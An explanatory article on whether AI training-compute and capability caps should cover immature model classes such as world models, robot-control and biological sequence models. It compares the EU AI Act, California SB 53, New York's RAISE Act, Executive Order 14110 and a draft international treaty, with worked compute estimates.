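# Should Limits on AI Training Compute or Capability Cover Model Types That Are Still Immature?

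## What would a cap limit, and what makes a model class immature?

A limit on AI development is a rule that stops developers from building AI systems beyond some stated point. It can be a statute, a treaty or an agreement among companies. Most people who draft such limits have large language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing. Drafters also have to decide whether the limit covers other model classes, which are families of systems that share a method or a kind of data. Some of these classes are young, weak or poorly understood. Leaving a class out may give developers a way around the limit, but including one that nobody has yet measured may set the limit at the wrong point or stop harmless work.

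### Training compute

Most proposed limits apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

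A small example gives a sense of scale. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A training run of 10²² FLOP then takes

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses sixteen chips running for a week as an example of a run too large for a hobbyist to start by accident. Chips seldom work at full speed throughout a run, so a real one could take two or three times as long. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the estimate in the law journal article. Sixteen H100s would need about forty years to do that much computation, which is why only companies with very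 large data centres train models of this size.

Two rules with the same compute threshold can still count different work. Most published estimates count only the last run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later stages, such as the generation of artificial training data and post-training, the further training done after pre-training. Inference, which means running the finished model to get outputs, is not counted. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, found that none of the thresholds it examined addressed inference.

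### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute, whereas a threshold allows it but triggers duties such as reporting or testing. The AI laws in force use thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold carries "systemic risk". The provider may still train and sell the model, but must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also attaches duties to a compute figure, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order until President Trump revoked it.

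The same compute threshold can trigger different kinds of rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would halt work on systems above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU's act uses the same figure to trigger tests and paperwork.

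A capability cap forbids building or using a model above a stated level of measured ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes one alongside the pause. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a narrower cap on the ability of the models that companies may use to automate their own AI research, with a ceiling that could rise over time.

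A third version uses perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text (a lower score is better). Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in an essay of 22 November 2026 that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He did not name a first limit or a date for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

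As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted a binding cap of either kind. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee after the November midterm elections. It had faced long odds in September's Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, but not enough seats to override a presidential veto on their own. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, while an override takes 67 and 290 votes. A treaty is also unlikely for now, because Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported.

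Other plans are at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines US legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, though Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. California's latest safety package, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, was also only a proposal when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described it on 20 November in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Companies have sometimes paused training voluntarily. OpenAI did so in September with its most capable models, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. A voluntary pause doesn't bind other companies, and the company that started it can end it at any time.

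### Why drafters count compute

Drafters are worried about what models can do, and several of them would rather limit capability directly. The notes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement state this preference, but the draft sets its limits in FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A rule against training a dangerous model has to apply before the model exists, so it is hard to base on capability, and the planned compute is one of the few things anyone can check at that point.

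The law journal article lists further advantages of a compute threshold: compute can be quantified, an inspector can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a cap, objects to relying on tests of ability because testers find only the dangers they think to look for. It would use such tests secondarily, to recalibrate the compute threshold over time.

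Compute can stand in for ability because of scaling laws, which researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. These laws relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, its size and the amount of data. When all three grow together, the error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Performance on real tasks improves less evenly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Those who think the jumps are real reply that an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, so the jump is what matters to a user.

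Pachocki's essay describes the same unevenness at a larger scale. On OpenAI's main internal dataset, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in written steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. According to Pachocki, nobody could have predicted that those abilities would appear at those values. OpenAI measured these figures on its own codebase, and outsiders cannot yet compare them with another laboratory's.

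The ability a developer can get from a given amount of training compute also grows over time as algorithms improve. According to research cited in the law journal article, the gain for language models and image classifiers is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a developer under a fixed cap could reach a level of ability that once took sixteen times the compute. Many post-training methods add as much ability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few add more than a twentyfold increase would.

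For this reason, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an early proposal for an international compute limit, would let an agency lower the limit as methods improve, or raise it if safety allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates a harsher conclusion from the researcher Sara Hooker, that fixed thresholds will probably fail because the relation between compute and risk is so uncertain. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among specialists, some of whom accept compute thresholds only alongside measures closer to the risk itself. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number.

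The argument so far has mostly concerned language models, the class with the longest record of scaling. The same number of FLOP may produce a quite different level of ability in another class, and for some classes nobody has worked out the relationship.

### Three tests of immaturity

No statute defines an immature model class. The term here means a class whose growth in ability with more compute, and whose dangers, are not yet well measured. Three tests make it more definite:

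- There is no established relation between compute and ability. Researchers have not trained enough models of the class, over a wide enough range of sizes, to say what ten times the compute would buy.
- There is no agreed test of danger. Evaluators have no shared procedure for deciding whether a given model of the class could do serious harm.
- There is little deployment. Few people use such models outside laboratories, so there is almost no record of accidents or misuse to learn from.

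Each of these is a matter of degree. Language models have a good scaling record and hundreds of millions of users, but Bommasani and colleagues still note a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" for them. A strict reader could call every model class immature on that count, so the label works best as a comparison with language models.

Immature models can also be dangerous. MegaSyn, a tool that chemists used to design drugs, needed too little compute to be covered by a cap set for chatbots. But when researchers reversed its goal, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

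### The candidate classes

World models predict how a scene will change, often as video, and how it will respond to an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, shown in August 2025, generates a landscape that a user can walk through for a few minutes. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left at the end of that year to start a company built around world models. At the start of 2026, world models had strong demonstrations but modest use, and there was no common measure of their ability comparable to the benchmarks for language models.

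Robot-control models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence both released such models in 2025, and late that year another start-up, Generalist AI, reported that its models improved predictably with more data and compute. If the company's claim about its own product holds up, the class has begun to mature by the first test. Many of these systems start from a language model that has already learned to interpret images, so they could be considered either a new class or a late stage of an old one.

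Biological sequence models learn from DNA or proteins as language models learn from text. They are the most mature of the candidates. Biologists use them daily, and training Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, took on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP. In September 2025, scientists at the institute and Stanford reported that they had used models from the same family to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. Other models in the class are far smaller. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed very little compute compared with a large language model, and according to the law journal article, a compute threshold may restrict nothing in practice in such fields.

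Diffusion text models start with masked or scrambled text and refine all of it over several steps, while an ordinary language model writes one token at a time. Google showed an experimental version in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells one. The case for calling them immature is weak, because they produce the same kind of output as a chatbot and evaluators can give them the same tests for dangerous capabilities. A perplexity limit would fit them less well, because the usual training method gives only an upper bound on their perplexity.

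Systems that keep learning after release change their internal settings as people use them. Most commercial models stay fixed between versions, and at the start of 2026 systems that keep learning were still largely a research subject, with prototypes from Google among others. Such a system has no final training run, so its total compute keeps growing, and the results of a safety test apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

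Methods outside deep learning include logical reasoning engines, automated search for programs, and evolutionary methods that breed and select candidate solutions. Some are older than the neural networks now in use, and none is known to rival large language models across general tasks. The more successful recent examples are hybrids, such as Google DeepMind's geometry solver, which pairs a language model with a logic engine. A purely symbolic system may perform few floating-point operations, but a rule can also count integer operations, as Biden's order did.

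The label "immature" is open to dispute for nearly all of these. A developer who would gain an exemption has a reason to call its systems immature, and a supporter of a strict cap has a reason to doubt that label. A class's status can also change quickly, since a single well-funded series of training runs can give it a scaling record it previously lacked.

### The drafter's choices

The simplest way for a drafter to cover an immature model class now is default coverage, a rule that binds every class unless an exception is granted. Applying the rule requires only a FLOP count, so nobody needs to understand the class first, but the threshold will carry over from language models whether or not it suits the new class.

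The drafter can instead set a separate limit for the class. Biden's order similarly set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Setting a separate limit well requires some knowledge of what a given amount of compute can achieve in that field, which is missing for an immature class.

An exemption, or carve-out, leaves the class outside the rule. It depends heavily on how the class is defined, because developers will read the definition closely and some may design systems to fit it. In its statement, OpenAI asks for shared standards that "accommodate different technical approaches", which could equally support a special limit for a new method or one rule for all.

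The remaining choice is to defer, leaving the class out for now and providing for a return to it. The return may depend on a date, as with a sunset clause, which ends the deferral unless lawmakers renew it. It may also depend on a trigger, which is an observable event that brings the class under the limit, such as the publication of a scaling law or a model reaching a set score on a test of danger. If the drafter uses a trigger, someone must have enough access to the systems to watch for the event and the authority to act when it happens.

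## Which model classes do today's AI laws reach?

The main AI laws don't mention immature model classes as such. Whether they cover one depends on a training compute threshold and on how each law defines the models it regulates. For a new class, the definition often matters more, although the threshold gets most of the attention. A model that doesn't meet the definition isn't covered, however much compute its developer used.

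### The European Union's two compute lines

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. The definition doesn't mention language or any particular design. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so an experimental model in a laboratory usually isn't covered by these rules. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes essential to a service for others.

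The Act offers no way to measure generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough one. The Commission, which is the EU's executive body, decided that nobody could draw up a precise list of the abilities a general model must have. It chose an indicative criterion with two parts:

- The model's training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
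- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The compute figure comes from a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For language models, engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches the line at

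10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 17 trillion. A model with 100 billion parameters gets there with only 170 billion tokens.

The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. It raised the figure because the smaller models on its reference list came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The change makes the Act less likely to cover young model classes, since many of them begin in such groups.

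The European Commission justifies the second part by arguing that language makes a model useful for more tasks than any other kind of output, because it can convey knowledge and reasoning as well as conversation. Image and video generators are useful for fewer tasks, but the Commission considers their output flexible enough to count. This fairly described the models on sale in 2025. Yann LeCun and other researchers who build world models expect broad ability to come from learning how the physical world behaves, with language playing a smaller part. If they are right, the criterion will not cover some of the most capable systems.

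A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that misses it can still qualify if it can do an unusually wide range of them. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules.

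The Act's better-known threshold is a hundred times higher and applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The Act presumes that these models pose systemic risk if their training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must estimate its compute before the main pre-training run starts and, if it expects to cross the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. It can then argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

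That procedure relies on the model's class having a track record. The Commission asks for evidence that includes benchmark results, either achieved or forecast from scaling analyses. The developer of a very large world model would have few accepted benchmarks to report and no established scaling law to forecast from. It might struggle to show that a harmless model was harmless, and the Commission would have little to check the claim against.

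The Act accommodates systems that keep learning after release fairly well. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's life, starting from the main pre-training run, and expects the provider to keep counting the compute used. If a company releases such a system at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its further learning uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, the system reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after four months. The company must then assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model is in use.

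### World, robot and protein models in the EU

The guidelines don't name world models, robot-control models or protein models. But their examples of other specialised models, most of them trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, allow a reasonable guess about how the guidelines apply to these three.

In the Commission's view, models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or write songs from a prompt meet the indicative criterion but are too narrow to be general-purpose. Models that only play chess or video games, and models of weather patterns or physical systems, do not meet the criterion because they produce no language, images or video from text.

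A world model such as Genie 3, which produces a moving landscape from a written prompt, looks like a text-to-video model. If it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, it would meet both parts of the criterion, and whether it was covered would then depend on the range of things it could do. The Commission would probably group a model that could simulate only road traffic with the image sharpener. A model that could generate almost any scene and respond to a user's actions would be much harder to call narrow.

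Other world models predict the next state of a scene in an abstract internal form, rather than as pictures, and a planning program can use these predictions directly. LeCun has long promoted this type of design. The closest example in the guidelines is the model of physical systems, so these designs would probably fall outside the Act's general-purpose rules at any amount of compute, unless the Commission could show that one was unusually general. Two models with the same purpose, and perhaps the same abilities, could therefore be treated differently because only one displays its predictions as video.

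A robot-control model turns camera images into movements, much as a game-playing model turns screen images into moves, so by analogy it falls outside the rules. It is covered if the developer started from a language model and the finished system can still hold a conversation, because it then generates text. Even so, a robotics company that adapts another firm's model doesn't automatically take on a provider's duties. The European Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the robotics company could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP for robot training without becoming a provider. Above that amount, it would only have to document its own changes and the new data.

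Product-safety law also covers robots, whatever kind of model controls them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the details. A robot-control model may therefore have to meet safety requirements as a machine component even though the general-purpose rules don't cover it.

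Protein models produce strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Treating these strings as text would not fit the Commission's reasoning well, since nobody communicates or argues in amino acids. The Commission's physical-systems example is again the closest match. The same is true of DNA models, so Evo 2 probably falls outside the criterion even though it used more than twenty times the threshold compute. A model that designed proteins and also discussed the designs in English would be harder to exclude.

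Diffusion text models generate text, so the criterion applies to them as it does to ordinary chatbots. Logic engines and evolutionary programs that write software also generate text, because the Commission counts code as text. But training them seldom takes anything close to 10²³ FLOP, so they would have to qualify through the exception for unusual breadth.

### Designation and revision in the EU

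The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The list also includes the type of input and output, with biological sequences as an example, so the drafters evidently considered models other than chatbots.

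The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text, covers the classification of "a general-purpose AI model". The Commission can therefore designate a model below the compute line, but only if the model meets the general-purpose definition. A model that only designed dangerous proteins would be out of reach unless the Commission first established that it was general. The Commission could argue that the annex mentions biological sequences because models of them can count as general-purpose. A developer could reply that the annex refers to general models that also handle sequences. Only the Court of Justice could settle that dispute.

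Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ figure, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without reopening the whole text. These acts can change the thresholds for systemic risk but not the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3. The guidelines are easier to change. If the Commission wanted world models or robot-control models to count as general-purpose models, it could start by adding their outputs to the indicative criterion. It has already left open the possibility of using benchmarks in that criterion.

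LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early that year listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities. The note put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond the end of the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update of the threshold but had received no commitment. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

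The official text as of 27 July 2026 still gives 10²⁵ FLOP. The Omnibus delayed many of the Act's other duties but left the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. There is also no sign of new guidelines. Mondaq dates the existing guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake.

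Most of the pressure to revise the threshold came from the growing number of large general-purpose models above it. Raising the threshold would relieve that pressure, but it would also let developers of every other class of model train larger models before the presumption applied. Better criteria for designation would be more useful for a class that becomes dangerous at low compute, but the Commission had given that part of the work lower priority.

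### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

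California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

SB 53's test of generality is its definition of "foundation model", which requires that a model be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the statute has no list of outputs, so a robot-control model that could cook, clean and assemble furniture might qualify even if it produced no text, and a world model might qualify even if it produced no images.

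A protein model would less easily meet the "generality of output" criterion, since everything it produces is a protein. The phrase "designed for" also gives some weight to the developer's intentions. A company could describe a fairly versatile model as a specialist tool, and a regulator would then have to argue about what the company's engineers meant to build.

For now, the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exclude most of these models anyway. Training Evo 2, among the largest biological models, took about a fiftieth of that, and no robot-control model is known to have reached the threshold. California also gives officials no power like the EU's to designate a smaller model that looks dangerous. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up that scaled up an unfamiliar method would have lighter duties than an established laboratory,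 even if its model crossed the threshold.

The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature has to make any change. The review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at foundation models at the frontier of AI development, so it takes the foundation-model requirement as given. Officials could suggest a new compute figure fairly easily, but a proposal to cover specialised models would go beyond the definitions that the statute lists for review.

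Newsom requested a report when he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani and colleagues restricted it to the "new technological paradigm" that foundation models power. They also warned that early policy choices can shape a technology's governance for a long time. Legislators in other states have since borrowed from California's text, which makes its definitions harder to replace.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the signed law, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A clause like that can cover a small model distilled from a frontier model, but it would not cover a new class of model developed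 without one.

Illinois' SB 315 is a similar measure. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills to require published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. As with the other measures, whether SB 315 covers a new model class depends on how it defines a frontier model. If the definition includes only general-purpose models, SB 315 does not cover a specialised biology model, however much compute was used to train it.

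### A separate line for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which in effect covered every model class by default. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a young and specialised class.

The order didn't explain how its drafters chose a threshold one-thousandth of the general one. They were clearly worried about biological weapons, because the order's description of dangerous models includes those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire such weapons. A model trained only on biological sequences uses all of its compute on one subject, so it can become very good at that subject while remaining small compared with chatbots. A single threshold of 10²⁶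 operations would have missed every such model that existed at the time.

The drafters may also have looked at the largest models of the day. GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the compute set as the general threshold. ESM-2, a protein model that Meta released in 2022, used roughly 7 × 10²² operations, or about 70 per cent of the biological threshold. On this reading, each threshold roughly matched the most compute developers had already used for that class of model. This was a sensible way to draw attention to new and larger models, but setting thresholds this way doesn't show how much compute makes a biological model dangerous.

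At least one model had already passed the line. The Chinese company BioMap and its academic partners had described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, in July 2023. The usual estimate gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations,

six times the figure in the order, although a US reporting rule could hardly compel a Chinese developer to report. In June 2024 the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which had taken about 10²⁴ operations. Evo 2 took about twice as much, but the Arc Institute released it only after the order was gone.

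The lower compute threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data was open to several objections. A model trained on biological sequences mixed into a larger collection of ordinary text would fall under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, even if it was trained on more sequence data than a specialist model. The lower threshold also left out chemistry models. It wouldn't have applied at any size to MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that proposed nerve agents, because MegaSyn worked with small molecules rather than DNA or proteins.

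Another objection is that the choice of data may matter more than the amount of compute. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing them. A smaller model trained on those genomes could be more dangerous than Evo 2. Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds also applies here. *Beyond Training* summarises her as arguing that more compute doesn't always bring more risk.

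The order also caused some confusion by tying the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. A small model trained only on DNA might have met the order's threshold for biological models without fitting this definition.

These weaknesses were tolerable because developers who crossed the threshold only had to file a report. If the figure was wrong, either a few laboratories filed unnecessary reports or the government lost some warning. As a cap, the same figure would have stopped both ESM3 and Evo 2, though nobody had tied it to a level of danger. The order also allowed for error by making both thresholds provisional. They were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent conditions, which the Secretary could then update regularly.

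President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it, which ended both lines. Federal law appears to have no successor to the biological line. Federal policy has concentrated on the steps between a computer design and a physical organism. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to restrict funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens and to revise the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and for the government to test frontier AI systems for biological risks. Federal criminal law forbids developing biological weapons, regardless of the tools used.

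None of this puts a general duty on the developer of a specialised biological model to report it or test it before release. The state laws don't either, because their compute threshold is too high and their definitions cover only general-purpose models. Precautions such as leaving viral genomes out of the training data therefore depend largely on the developer's own judgement.

### Scope and updating compared

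| Law | Line | Classes reached | Classes missed | Means of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP, with language, text-to-image or text-to-video output (indicative only) | Language and diffusion text models; image and video generators; probably world models that turn text into video | Probably protein models, most robot-control models and world models without visual output, unless unusually general | Commission can revise its guidelines; a change to the definition needs new legislation |
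| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation below it | General-purpose models only | Any class outside the general-purpose definition | Delegated acts for the figure; designation for single models |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including post-training | Foundation models with any type of output | Specialised models; all models below the line | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology; legislature decides |
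| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California | Much as in California | Legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110, general line (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any class | Models below the line | Secretary of Commerce could revise it |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological line (revoked) | Over 10²³ operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Models trained on mixed data; chemistry tools such as MegaSyn | Secretary of Commerce could revise it |

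## How do proposed caps treat methods that do not exist yet?

The AI laws now in force describe the kinds of model that were on sale when legislators wrote them. A cap might have to last for decades, so its drafters have more reason to plan for methods that nobody has invented yet. Some proposals define AI so broadly that almost any method qualifies. Others would limit something that every developer needs, such as chips, or would make companies wait before they use one model to build the next.

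### A draft treaty with three bands

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that held back superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Article IV sorts training runs by compute:

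- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or approval.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, and the drafters accept that no government could stop people from using them. They think governments could still prevent large modifications.

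The ban starts at a level low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal. Evo 2, the DNA model, would also have needed an exception. The drafters set the level low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They left small runs unrestricted because models trained with about 10²² FLOP had seemed harmless. Those models used the methods of mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about a method that works differently.

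To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would manage the system under a Director-General and could pause a single run or a whole class of runs if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

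### The definition of AI

Article II of the draft defines AI as any computer system that does work requiring thought, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it has no list of outputs or test of generality. World models, robot-control models and logic engines would all qualify as AI, and protein models probably would too.

The drafters adapted this wording from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. They concede that it may be too broad and that a final version should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. But they argue that if the agreement covered only machine learning, researchers might continue towards superintelligence by developing other kinds of AI.

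The definition of a training run is narrower. It covers any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, whether by the usual mathematical methods or by another kind of search or learning, but it describes parameters as settings that control how information moves through a neural network. A system that searches for useful computer programs or builds up logical rules may have no such settings. Its developer could accept that the system is AI and still deny that building it involved a training run.

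This matters because the compute bands apply only to training runs. Article I would still forbid anyone to develop superintelligence by any means. Another clause creates a presumption that unauthorised work in breach of Article IV is aimed at superintelligence, but that clause depends on the same bands, so it would not help here. Removing the reference to neural networks would probably close this gap.

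### One new method, clause by clause

Suppose that a start-up invents "relay training", an imaginary method in which many small neural networks teach one another. Its engineers first try it on eight H100 chips for three days. At full speed, that comes to

8 × 10¹⁵ × 259,200 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The run is in the free band, so the company doesn't have to report it. The chips can also stay in the company's own office, since the agreement requires monitored facilities only for clusters with more computing power than sixteen H100s.

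The company might still be breaking the rules on research. The agreement restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would make violations harder to detect, however much compute it uses. At first these restrictions would cover certain kinds of machine learning, which could well include relay training. The coalition could later extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A logic engine would therefore start outside the research limits and stay there unless officials decided it met that test.

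Next, the company plans a run of 4 × 10²² FLOP, which falls in the middle band. Runs in this band may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body maintains. Relay training isn't on the list, so the inspectors would have to refuse. They would also treat a novel method in a declared run as evidence that someone had done restricted research, so an honest inventor would have good reason not to apply.

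A dishonest actor could run the same job in secret on sixteen H100s, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. The job would take about a month at full speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years on the same chips, which the drafters consider too slow to be practical.

The company could instead ask the Coalition Technical Body to add relay training to the whitelist, but the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. Article IV sets no test for a method to pass and no deadline for an answer. Officials would also struggle to judge the method, because the most informative experiments would be medium-sized runs, which the whitelist forbids. The Technical Body might be able to allow these runs, since it can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations.

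It can also do so for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. If the company wanted to guide surgical robots, it might get permission for a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a presumption of approval for a smaller one. But the whitelist is in a separate clause that makes no exception for carve-outs. On a strict reading, the company could have permission for a very large run and still have to use an old method.

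Relay training might also turn out to be so efficient that a dangerous model needed only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Director-General could then lower the thresholds immediately, reduce the size of cluster that may go unmonitored, or widen the research limits. These emergency changes last thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves an extension. Either country could therefore end a limit on a method in which its own companies lead.

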